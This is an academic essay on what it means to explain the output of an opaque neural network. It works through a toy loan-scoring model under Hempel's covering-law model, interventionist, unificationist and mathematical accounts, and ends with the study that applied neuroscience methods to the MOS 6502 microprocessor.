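# Explaining the behaviour of opaque computational systems: from Hempel's covering-law model to machine-learning transparency

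## Explanation, opacity and a small credit model

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, billions of them in the largest networks. An engineer with access to the program can print every one of these numbers but may still be unable to say why the network turned down a particular person for a loan. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the label "black box" to the fact that people can see a network's structure but cannot understand its inner workings.

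Whether the printout explains the refusal depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have disagreed about that since the 1940s. Some say an explanation is a derivation from laws, others say it is a description of a mechanism, and others say it is an answer to a question somebody has asked. The printout is an explanation on some of these views but not on others. This matters because lenders and courts now have to decide what counts as explaining a computer's decision.

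### The toy credit model

A network with only a handful of numbers makes the question easier to handle. Imagine a lender who scores loan applicants on two inputs: x1, monthly income in thousands of euros, and x2, the number of months the applicant is in arrears on earlier debts. The network first computes two intermediate numbers, which engineers call hidden units:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 1)

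Here "max(0, …)" means that a negative result becomes zero. The network then combines the hidden units into a score:

s = h1 − 3·h2

The lender approves anyone whose score is above 1 and refuses everyone else.

An applicant who earns 1,000 euros a month and is a month and a half behind has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5. Then h1 is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and h2 is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The score is 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, and the lender refuses the loan.

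The weights of a network are the numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. The toy model has six: the 2 and the −1 that multiply income and arrears in h1, the 1 that multiplies arrears in h2, the constant −1 in h2, and the 1 and the −3 that multiply the hidden units in the score. Engineers call a constant like the one in h2 a "bias", but it also helps fix the output. The hidden units form one layer and the score another. A "deep" network has many layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its inputs.

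The toy model's weights are invented round numbers, whereas a real network's weights come from training. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast machine learning with older, rule-based programs, whose creators fully determined the predictions. In machine learning, the creators specify only how the program will learn to make predictions.

To train a credit model, the lender might first collect records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The weights start at arbitrary values. The training program runs each borrower's figures through the network, compares the score with what happened, and expresses the total mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats the process. Suppose one past borrower had the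 same figures as the applicant above but repaid in full. A score of −1 is too low for that borrower. Changing the −3 to −2.9 would raise the score to −0.95, so this record pushes the weight up, while the records of people who fell behind and defaulted push it down. After many rounds, the weights settle near values where these effects balance, and the engineers test the network on records kept out of the training. Since nobody chose the weights one by one, there is nobody to ask why a weight is −3 rather than −2.

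### What people ask to have explained

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the two parts of an explanation the names that philosophers still use. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the thing to be explained, and the explanans is the set of statements offered to account for it. The distinction between the sentence and the event it describes matters because one event fits many descriptions. "The lender refused this applicant" and "the lender refused this applicant but approved her neighbour" can both describe what the lender did one afternoon, but they call for different explanations.

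With machine learning, the explanandum is often a single output, such as this applicant's score of −1. The calculation above is at least a candidate explanation. But someone may also ask about a general pattern that one applicant's calculation doesn't show, such as how the model treats arrears. Up to one month, each extra month in arrears lowers the score by 1. Beyond one month, h2 also affects the score, and each extra month lowers it by 4 as long as h1 is above zero.

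Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes classifying requests for explanation by which part of the machine-learning process the person wants explained and which parts the answer may draw on. A model's inner workings may be relevant to people affected by a decision even if they only want the output explained, since a good explanation of the output may have to mention those workings. People sometimes overlook this when they say that those affected have no interest in the inner workings.

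A different question is how training arrived at the network's weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "prediction opacity" for the difficulty of understanding the function a network has learned and "learning opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how the network came to learn it. It finds that philosophers have analysed the sources of learning opacity much less thoroughly than those of prediction opacity. Explaining how a network came to learn its function requires what the philosopher Ernest Nagel called a "genetic" explanation. As *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) summarises it, such an explanation lays out the significant events that led from an earlier system to a later one.

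An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may only want to know whether the refusal was justified. The arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't settle whether a lender ought to penalise the second month of arrears four times as heavily as the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, philosophers intended their theories to cover why things happen, not the justification of a decision. Beisbart and Räz suspect, though, that people who claim a right to an explanation want a justification. They add that giving the reasons for a decision still requires some explanation of how it came about, if not a full account of the machinery. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that the whole problem of opacity stems from the human practice of explaining and justifying what we do.

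### Three accounts of explanation

The covering-law model is the oldest of the three main accounts. Carl Hempel published an early version in 1942, and his 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim contains the classic statement. The model holds that explaining an event means deriving it from particular facts and at least one general law. In the paper's opening example, the mercury column of a thermometer placed in hot water dips briefly before it rises. The laws of thermal expansion, together with the fact that the heat reaches the glass before it reaches the mercury, entail the dip. Someone who knew these laws and facts beforehand could have expected it.

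Mechanistic explanation became prominent with Machamer, Darden and Craver's 2000 paper *Thinking About Mechanisms*, which drew its examples from neurobiology and related fields. The paper defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*). On this view, explaining a behaviour means showing which parts produce it, what each part does, and how they fit together. For the toy model, this would mean identifying h2 as the part that responds to arrears beyond the first month and showing how it lowers the score.

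Bas van Fraassen set out the pragmatic account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and Peter Achinstein published another version in 1983. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, and the question carries a contrast class, the alternatives that the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know why the lender approved a neighbour instead, or why it approved the same person last year, and an answer to one question may not answer the other. Hempel agreed that different audiences need to hear different things, but the pragmatists also think that context helps to settle whether something is an explanation at all.

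The dispute has carried over into AI research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, as a form of scientific realism, because it looks for the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. The paper takes what it calls the pragmatic side and treats explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. This is a slightly different use of "pragmatic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes usefulness for some general human goal from dependence on the interests of a particular audience. Hempel's model and James Woodward's interventionist account (2003) are both pragmatic in the first sense, but neither makes the correctness of an explanation depend on its audience. Hempel's model ties explanation to prediction, while on Woodward's account X helps to explain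 Y if changing X, with the rest held fixed, would change Y.

### Truth and understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim required the statements in an explanans to be true, which philosophers call a factivity condition. They rejected a weaker rule, which required only that the evidence strongly support the statements. Under that rule, an account that fitted all the evidence in one century and failed in the next would have been a correct explanation for a while and then stopped being one. They found it more natural to say that it had never been correct, however good the grounds for believing it.

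The condition rules out some explanations that an applicant would accept. Suppose the lender writes that the model lowered her score because of her address. She may find the letter convincing because she knows that many people in her district default. But the toy model has no input for an address, so the letter is false and does not explain her score.

Cases like this one made Hempel wary of tying explanation to understanding. In his day, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), understanding was thought of as a subjective sense that one's puzzlement has gone, and a poor explanation can produce that sense as well as a good one can. The psychologist Frank Keil has also shown that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not. Later philosophers, following Henk de Regt, separated the feeling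 of understanding from genuine understanding, and several treat the latter as an ability. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

An explanation is a set of statements, while understanding is something a person has or lacks, and it may take more than having the statements. Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid. This person has a correct explanation but, Skow thinks, does not understand why the paper turned red, because they have no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm objects that this standard is too strict, because people seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, and analyses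 grasp as, roughly, the ability to recognise instances of the properties that the explanation mentions. Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding is just knowledge of a correct explanation.

An applicant who hears that her arrears counted against her has learned something true, but she cannot tell from it whether paying off half a month would change the decision. Someone who understands the toy model can work out that h1 would rise to 1, h2 would fall to 0, and the score would be exactly 1. The lender would still refuse her, because the score must be above 1.

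In large networks, it is hard for an explanation to be both true and graspable. One could give the applicant the entire history of the output, including every weight and training record. This would be true, but Räz denies that it would be an explanation, because nobody could take it in. People therefore simplify, and Räz holds that every idealisation compromises truth to some degree. Catherine Elgin thinks this is tolerable because idealised models such as the ideal gas law give real understanding although they are, strictly speaking, false. Strevens thinks the falsehoods are harmless when they concern factors that make no difference to the thing explained. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, however, rejects approximate explanations of black boxes because they are bound to be wrong somewhere, and recommends models simple enough for a person to read directly. Räz worries that such models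 may predict less well, which he regards as another way of departing from the facts. But he cites results suggesting that simple models do about as well on data in tables, which is what most lenders have, and he thinks people should prefer them in that case.

### Opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning the steps that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

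The definition is relative to a person and a time, so the toy model can be opaque to an applicant who has never seen the formulas and clear to a reader who has just worked through them. It is not essentially opaque to either. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Beisbart and Räz point out that the same is true of deep networks, both during training and when a trained network processes a single input.

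The number of steps is only part of the problem. In the toy model, the hidden unit h1 sets income against arrears, and h2 measures arrears beyond the first month. The hidden units of a large network may have no such plain meaning, so a person could check every multiplication without finding out what the intermediate numbers stand for. Humphreys later called this "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the idea and notes that the features a network constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, so that nobody can tell how the model represents its subject.

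In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the scale and form of learned models. She wanted to match each one with the measures that could prevent harm, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains. The toy model shows why that is sensible. A lender who keeps the six weights secret can end the secrecy by publishing them, but this does little for an applicant who cannot read "max(0, x2 − 1)" and needs someone to teach or advise her. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise notes that a system may be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to users without the necessary skills. For a network with billions of weights, neither publication nor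 teaching would be enough.

Transparency, meaning access to a system's internals, therefore directly addresses only one of Burrell's sources of opacity. It also matters which internals people can see. Kathleen Creel (2020), whose analysis *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises, distinguishes knowledge of how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on a given occasion, including its hardware and input data. Suppose the applicant was only half a month in arrears, but a clerk typed 1.5 by mistake. With the right figure, her score would have been 1.5 and the lender would have approved the loan. Someone could study the formulas and the code without discovering the mistake, because it lies in the input data for that run.

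### Users, regulators and auditors

People who ask about a credit model also need the answer for different purposes. The applicant has to decide whether to dispute the refusal, pay off some debt and reapply, or try another lender, so she needs facts about her own case in terms she can follow. A regulator has to judge whether the lender's treatment of thousands of applicants is lawful, and a correct explanation of one refusal is little help with that. An auditor needs evidence to check the lender's statements against.

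Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the questions similarly. Interpretability covers how a model functions and how it produced a given output. Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for how people designed, tested and govern the system, which is a wider sense than access to internals. Traceability concerns the records that an investigation will need, such as the data sets, the labelling and the processes behind a decision. Someone has to keep these records consistently while the system runs. Without the right data, it may be impossible to produce an explanation afterwards, and the clerk's mistake would never be discovered.

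Mittelstadt reports a longer list from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute. On their list, an explanation of an AI system may cover the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data went into the decision and how, and what steps the organisation took to address fairness, safety and performance, and the social impact of its decisions. A printout of the model's weights can help explain the rationale, but it provides very little information about who is responsible or what the lender did to make its decisions fair.

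Even when two people ask the same question, one answer may not serve both. Räz considers giving experts the full explanation and laypeople a sketch of it. The sketch can mislead if it doesn't mention what it leaves out, but mentioning the omissions may overload the reader, which the sketch was supposed to prevent. He suggests offering the sketch together with an expert, who can explain what it leaves out in light of what the person is trying to do. He concedes that this would cost much more than sending everyone the same letter.

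## Deriving a network's output from its weights: the covering-law model

Researchers from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built a neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density, an independent risk factor for cancer. They trained it on 41,479 images and tested it on another 8,977. Its classifications matched expert assessments on 77% of the test images when it used four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and on 87% when it only separated dense tissue from non-dense. In later clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

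Suppose the network classes a patient's image as dense, and her doctor asks why. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that an explanation is already available. It would list every weight in the network's 18 layers, how the layers connect, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The classification can be calculated from this information. They hold that this calculation explains the classification in Hempel's sense.

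A standard network of this design has about eleven million weights, and reading them aloud at one per second would take more than four months. Erasmus and colleagues accept that most people would not understand such a list, but they deny that this makes it any less of an explanation.

### Hempel's schema

Hempel and Oppenheim set out the covering-law model as a schema:

C1, C2, …, Ck (particular facts)

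L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

Therefore: E (the explanandum)

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological (D-N) model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". It has four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, without which E would not follow. They must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test them. Finally, the premises must be true.

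The condition about laws excludes some arguments that are valid but explain nothing. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel gives the example of soap bubbles at the rim of a hot tumbler: the bubbles first expanded and then receded, therefore they first expanded.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanations and predictions have the same structure and differ only in timing. People explain an event when they find the premises after learning that it happened, and predict it when they derive it from the premises beforehand. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event from them. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" falls short, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

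The 1948 paper left statistical laws aside. Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) added an inductive mode of explanation to the deductive one. In an inductive-statistical explanation, the law gives a probability, and the premises make E highly likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a lender refuses 96% of applicants who are more than a month in arrears. That figure and the fact that an applicant is six weeks behind give good grounds for expecting a refusal.

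But the same applicant may have held one job for ten years, and the lender may approve 90% of such people. Both statistics are true, yet they lead to opposite expectations. Hempel responded with a "requirement of maximal specificity", under which, roughly, the law must use the narrowest group known to make a difference. For the toy credit model, that group is everyone with exactly this applicant's income and arrears. The lender refuses all of them, so the probability of refusal is 1 and the statistical explanation becomes deductive. The inductive version is more relevant to language models, which usually pick each word by a weighted random draw.

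Erasmus and colleagues use the covering-law model differently. They suggest that details of the training procedure, treated as statistical laws, together with facts about the training images, explain why the mammogram classifier is so accurate. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that Hempel wanted to explain single events, and that nobody has shown how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. The objection seems right for now. A suitable law might be that most networks of this design, trained on some 40,000 labelled mammograms, agree with radiologists at least three times in four. To support it, somebody would have to train many such networks and count how many reach that level of agreement.

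### The refusal as a derivation

The toy credit model is small enough for the whole derivation to fit on a few lines.

C1: The applicant's income is x1 = 1.

C2: Her arrears are x2 = 1.5.

L1: For every applicant, the network computes h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − 1).

L2: For every applicant, the score is s = h1 − 3·h2.

L3: The lender refuses every applicant whose score is not above 1.

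Therefore: The applicant's score is −1, and the lender refuses her.

The conclusion follows from these premises, but not from the two particular facts alone. Anyone with access to the system can test the laws by entering a different income. Someone who knew the premises could have predicted the refusal before she applied.

Hempel points out that the laws in any D-N explanation jointly imply a single narrower law that could replace them. He calls this a minimal covering law. In this case, it is "the lender refuses everyone who earns 1,000 euros a month and is a month and a half behind". That law is true and the refusal follows from it, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Hempel valued broader laws and saw finding them as an aim of science, but his conditions do not require them.

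The same premises also yield general patterns. For anyone more than a month behind whose h1 is above zero, the formulas simplify to s = 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 3, so a further month of arrears can lower s by 4 points, 1 through h1 and 3 through h2.

Hempel and Oppenheim believed that general laws can be explained by deriving them from other laws, as Kepler's laws are derived from Newton's. They admitted that they could not say exactly when such a derivation counts as an explanation. For example, Kepler's laws also follow from Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law of gases, but that derivation explains nothing. Páez takes the lack of a criterion to mean that Hempel's account cannot cover explanations of a whole model. That conclusion is too strong for the toy model, where the derivation plainly explains the pattern even without such a criterion.

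### Flagpoles and birth-control pills

The best-known objection to Hempel's model is the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same law. Both deductions meet the four conditions, but the length of the shadow does not explain the pole's height.

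The toy model has the same problem. An auditor who knows that the applicant earns 1,000 euros and scored −1 can deduce her arrears from the laws. With arrears of a month or less, she would have scored at least 1, and with more than two months, below −3. In between, the score is 5 − 4·x2, which equals −1 only if x2 is 1.5. But she fell behind because, say, she lost her job, not because the network gave her −1.

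Hempel discussed a similar case. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds to swing there and back, and a single law lets one derive the period from the length or the length from the period. People accept only the first derivation as an explanation, perhaps because they can change the length at will and so control the period. Hempel was not persuaded by this reason, because people can also change the period at will by changing the length. He concluded that common sense offers no clear way to decide such cases.

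Wesley Salmon's counterexample to the covering-law model concerns irrelevant facts. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, and no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant. Therefore Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the pills do not explain why Jones does not become pregnant.

We can reproduce this in the toy model by adding a third input, x3, the last digit of the applicant's telephone number, with a weight of zero, so that h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2 + 0·x3). If the applicant's number ends in 7, the lender could write to her that it refuses everyone who earns 1,000 euros, is a month and a half behind and has a number ending in 7, and that she meets all three conditions. Everything in the letter would be true, and the deduction would even need the telephone number, because the lender's law covers only numbers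 ending in 7.

Erasmus and colleagues consider a related example, "hexed salt", which dissolves in water as all salt does. In their view, mentioning the hex makes the explanation worse but doesn't destroy it. They add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in this way. But some of that complexity can be irrelevant to a particular output. An applicant with the same income who is only half a month behind has h2 = 0 and a score of 1.5. Her score would be the same if the weight of −3 were −300, yet a complete list of weights includes it. In a network with eleven million weights, many may have no effect on the output for a given image, and the list doesn't show which ones.

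### Woodward's interventions

Woodward's interventionist account handles both counterexamples with one test, whether changing X would change Y. The change must be an *intervention*, meaning that it overrides whatever normally fixes the value of X, affects Y only through X, and is not accompanied by a change in anything else that influences Y.

Suppose the auditor reruns the toy model with arrears of 0.9 and the same income. The score rises from −1 to 1.1, and the lender would approve the loan, so the arrears help to explain the refusal. The auditor then overwrites the stored score with 2. The applicant is still a month and a half behind, so the score does not explain the arrears. Changing the last digit of the telephone number from 7 to 2 does not change the score, so the digit does not help to explain the refusal, even though a valid deduction can cite it.

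The test also answers Hempel's doubt about the pendulum. Shortening the pendulum to change its period doesn't show that the length depends on the period, because the change starts with the length. To test for that dependence, one has to alter the period in some other way, such as by taking the pendulum to the Moon, where it swings more slowly but its length is unchanged.

Erasmus and colleagues agree that Woodward's account may help with explanatory relevance, but they decline to adopt it because it has pragmatic elements, since Woodward wants explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying" than those of the older models. This is a weak reason, because whether the score changes when the arrears change does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying. The account would also suit their purpose, since an output can depend on an input however many weights lie between them.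 Páez likewise thinks a counterfactual account would have been the more natural choice.

### Complexity and interpretation

They aim to defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They illustrate it with a steel bearing that rolls across a table towards a magnet. A short explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A longer one replaces this with detailed laws about induced forces and motion, and adds the friction of the table and the starting distance. The longer explanation is harder to understand, but the bearing's movement can still be deduced from it, because having more premises does not make a valid deduction invalid.

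This is hard to dispute on Hempel's definition. A defender of the pragmatic account would dispute the definition itself, since it leaves out the person asking for the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding depends partly on the person, so someone's failure to understand doesn't mean there is no explanation. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists, who have their own reasons for thinking that an explanation has to suit its audience.

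On this view, people who ask for explainable AI want *interpretation*, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish several kinds, including *local* interpretation, which explains only some of the cases that the original covered. For instance, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, a local interpretation of its behaviour on positive numbers is "the output equals the input". The toy model has a local interpretation too. For applicants at most a month behind, whose arrears are no more than twice their income figure, the score is 2·x1 − x2. This formula is shorter than the full set and exactly true of those applicants.

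Other interpretations use *approximation*. An engineer replaces the network with a simpler function, such as a decision tree, that produces similar outputs. Páez draws on Rudin's point that these replacements must be wrong for some inputs, and concludes that they fail Hempel's condition of truth.

Hempel had faced a version of this problem in physics. Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration, but Newton's theory implies that their acceleration increases slightly as they fall. Newton's theory therefore strictly contradicts the law it is supposed to explain. Hempel's solution was that Newton's theory implies only that Galileo's law is very nearly correct for short falls near the ground. A lender could similarly say that a simple rule gives the same decision as its network for 97% of applicants. Even if true, this would not explain a refusal to an applicant among the other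 3%.

So the claim that networks are already explainable is of little use to the patient or the applicant, since what they need now counts as interpretation rather than explanation. Courts have not adopted this vocabulary, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a bare formula is not an adequate explanation for the person affected.

### Are the weights laws?

Páez's main objection is that nothing in a trained network counts as a law. Hempel insisted that a law cannot be a summary of particular facts. His example of a generalisation that isn't a law is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if true, it doesn't explain why any member is bald or give any reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were on the board. Páez thinks that a description of a network is a similar summary. It lists the particular weights (one is 2, another is −1, and so on)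 of a device that somebody made from one set of data for one purpose.

A single weight is a particular fact. But L1 and L2 in the derivation differ from the statement about the school board because they cover every combination of income and arrears, including those no applicant has submitted, and imply what this applicant's score would have been if she had owed less. Hempel also refused to require that a law have a minimum number of actual instances.

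L1 and L2 still pose a difficulty because they are about one particular object, this lender's network. Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow fundamental laws to mention particular objects, but they allowed "derivative" laws, which follow from fundamental ones, to do so. Their example was a true generalisation about how bodies fall on the Moon.

Taken literally, Hempel and Oppenheim's definition does not cover the network's rule. A derivative law has to follow from fundamental laws, and no law of nature implies that this lender's file contains a −3. But Galileo's law seems to fail the same test. To derive it from Newton's laws, Hempel and Oppenheim had to add the mass and radius of the earth, which are particular facts. In 1965 Hempel accepted that Galileo's law explains things although it mentions the earth, and he warned against assuming that every law about particular objects can be derived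 from fundamental ones. The network's rule is therefore no worse off in this respect than an accepted law of physics. Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, so no stronger conclusion is possible.

One can also avoid mentioning the lender by moving the weights from the laws to the particular facts. The general premise is then that any network with this wiring, weights w and inputs x outputs score y. But this is a mathematical truth, which would hold whatever the world was like. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed some of the laws in an explanation of an empirical fact to be true by logic or meaning alone, but not all of them.

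The missing law is that a processor of a given type, when it is working normally, carries out the multiplications and additions its program specifies. Experiments can test this general statement, but people leave it out because they take it for granted. Including it makes the derivation of the score meet Hempel's conditions, which answers the objection that networks contain no laws. The step from the score to the refusal is less secure, because L3 is a company policy and holds only as long as the staff follow it.

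Páez also doubts that networks are regular enough for deterministic laws. He says that the same kinds of input do not always lead to the correct decision, and that a repeated run may give a different one. But the derivation explains the loan refusal just as well if the refusal was a mistake and the applicant would have repaid. His point about repeated runs conflicts with his statement later in the chapter that a trained model does not behave stochastically.

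He adds that the effect of one input depends on all the others, so no single law could express it. In the toy model, another month of arrears can lower the score by 1, 3 or 4 points, depending on the applicant's income and existing arrears, but two short formulas cover every case. For a large network the formulas would be enormous, but that would only make them hard to understand.

### An account on which complexity counts

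In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), Prasetya pointed out that Erasmus and colleagues had left out Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. For Kitcher, science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many kinds of phenomena. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they tightly restrict what may fill their blanks. Newton's mechanics does well on all these criteria, since the same few laws yield the orbits of the planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

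On this account, the mammogram classifier's outputs have no unifying explanation. Prasetya grants that the classifier's pattern is stringent, since only numbers that encode the pixels of an image can fill the blanks. But the classifier works only on images of breast tissue, and deriving its outputs takes a huge number of premises, because Prasetya counts every weight as a premise. Complexity therefore does make a thing less explainable on this account.

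Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, though it may advance understanding less. But Kitcher used the comparison between more and less unified sets to exclude derivations such as those of the flagpole's height and the hexed salt. If a less unified set is enough for an explanation, these derivations count as explanations again.

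A better answer is to question how Prasetya counts patterns. An astronomer who derives an orbit from Newton's laws must also supply masses, positions and velocities, and nobody counts these as extra laws. If the weights are particular facts too, only a few patterns remain: each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function and passes on the result. The same patterns apply to many other networks. Erasmus and Brunet come close to this point when they note that the classifier's architecture can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories. Prasetya could still reply that all the conclusions are about what networks output, a narrow range compared with that of Newton's laws.

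### Can anyone check the weights?

Páez argues that even if a list of weights would explain an output, nobody can know that the list is true. He says nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers. He also cites the problem of *identifiability*, which is that training data usually cannot determine which of many equally good sets of weights a network has. He thinks the true description of the model exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

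The weights in the toy model are not identifiable from its scores alone. Doubling the weights in the first hidden unit, so that h1 = max(0, 4·x1 − 2·x2), and halving h1's weight in the score from 1 to 0.5 leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Someone who can only submit applications and look at the scores therefore cannot tell which version the lender uses.

Páez's point is wrong as a general claim about neural networks, because anyone who has the file of weights can read them. Identifiability concerns what can be inferred from data, and the lender's engineers, like anyone who downloads a model with published weights, don't have to infer the weights. They do need to know which version of the file produced the decision, but good records can establish that.

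An applicant who receives a list of six weights cannot tell whether the lender actually used them, and neither can an auditor whom the lender allows only to send in test cases. Both lack a reason to believe the explanation, but the list may still be one. Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises to be true but did not require that anyone be able to prove it, and they noted that nobody can ever be certain that a statement is a law.

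An outsider can also learn a good deal about a network without seeing its weights. In both versions of the toy model, reducing the arrears from 1.5 to 0.9 raises the score to 1.1. A test case is enough to establish this, and Woodward's account requires this kind of fact.

### Causes or mathematics

Besides Hempel's model, Erasmus and colleagues apply Salmon's causal-mechanical account, on which an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that led to an event. They describe the passage of a mammogram through the network's layers as a causal process, and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. They also think the mechanistic account fits. Páez objects that all of this is only analogy, because the nodes pass numbers to each other and numbers do not causally interact. He concedes that the electronics are causal, but he sees no way to match them to the operations in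 the hidden layers, and each run may use different physical parts of the computer.

This is a fair criticism of loose talk about artificial neurons, but it goes too far. While a network is running, the value of a hidden unit is stored in the computer's memory, and a programmer can print it. Its location may change from run to run, but the stored value is still physical. If an engineer changes the −3 in the toy model's file, the machine prints a different score for the applicant on the next run. That is a physical change with a physical effect, so it satisfies Woodward's test without any analogy to the brain.

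Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Páez that, strictly speaking, a machine-learning system contains no causes, because it is an abstract object. The same program can run on many computers, and people can say that a computer ran a program wrongly, which would make no sense if the program were just whatever the computer did. Explaining an output is therefore more like explaining a fact in mathematics.

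Buijsman still thinks a network's output can be explained, because it depends on the input in the sense that a different input could have led to a different output. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a network's inputs, weights or training data can meet the revised conditions.

This idea is awkward in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a theory from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley that makes sense of supposing otherwise by admitting impossible worlds. Questions about inputs can be answered more easily, by running the system on the other input and observing the output.

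Without causes, however, the flagpole problem comes back, because equations can be solved for the input as well as the output. Engineers have tools that calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Some philosophers reply that the dependence still goes one way, since many inputs could produce the same output. This doesn't help with the toy model, where an income of 1 and a score of −1 leave only one possible value for the arrears.

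Buijsman's own solution uses the order in which a program's steps run. The computer must read the arrears before it calculates the score, and changing the score during the run would not change the arrears. He acknowledges that this solution relies on causation in the machines that run the program.

That is a large concession when explaining a single refusal. If a memory fault turns an applicant's correct score of 1.5 into −1.5, the lender refuses her even though the network's mathematics implies that she should have been approved. Only what happened in that computer on that day explains the refusal. An explanation therefore needs both the mathematics and the history of the machine, which is easy to overlook because the two agree when everything works properly.

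The mathematical view is more convincing for questions that are not about any particular run. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem showing that, except in special cases, predictions cannot satisfy several common statistical definitions of fairness at once if, for instance, more women than men have the disease being tested for. This explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one definition is unfair by another. The conflict is not caused by any event inside a computer, and changing the weights would not remove it.

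## A microprocessor with every transistor on view

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from the 1970s. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. Engineers know how it works down to the last transistor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether someone who didn't know how the chip works could find out using the standard methods of neuroscience.

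Jonas and Kording had better data about their microprocessor than any neuroscientist has about a brain. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with no player input. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated the chip as an animal and the three games as its behaviours.

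### What a good explanation of the chip looks like

Jonas and Kording judged their results against an account of explanation that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr thought one has to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes to do so, and the implementational level covers the hardware that carries them out.

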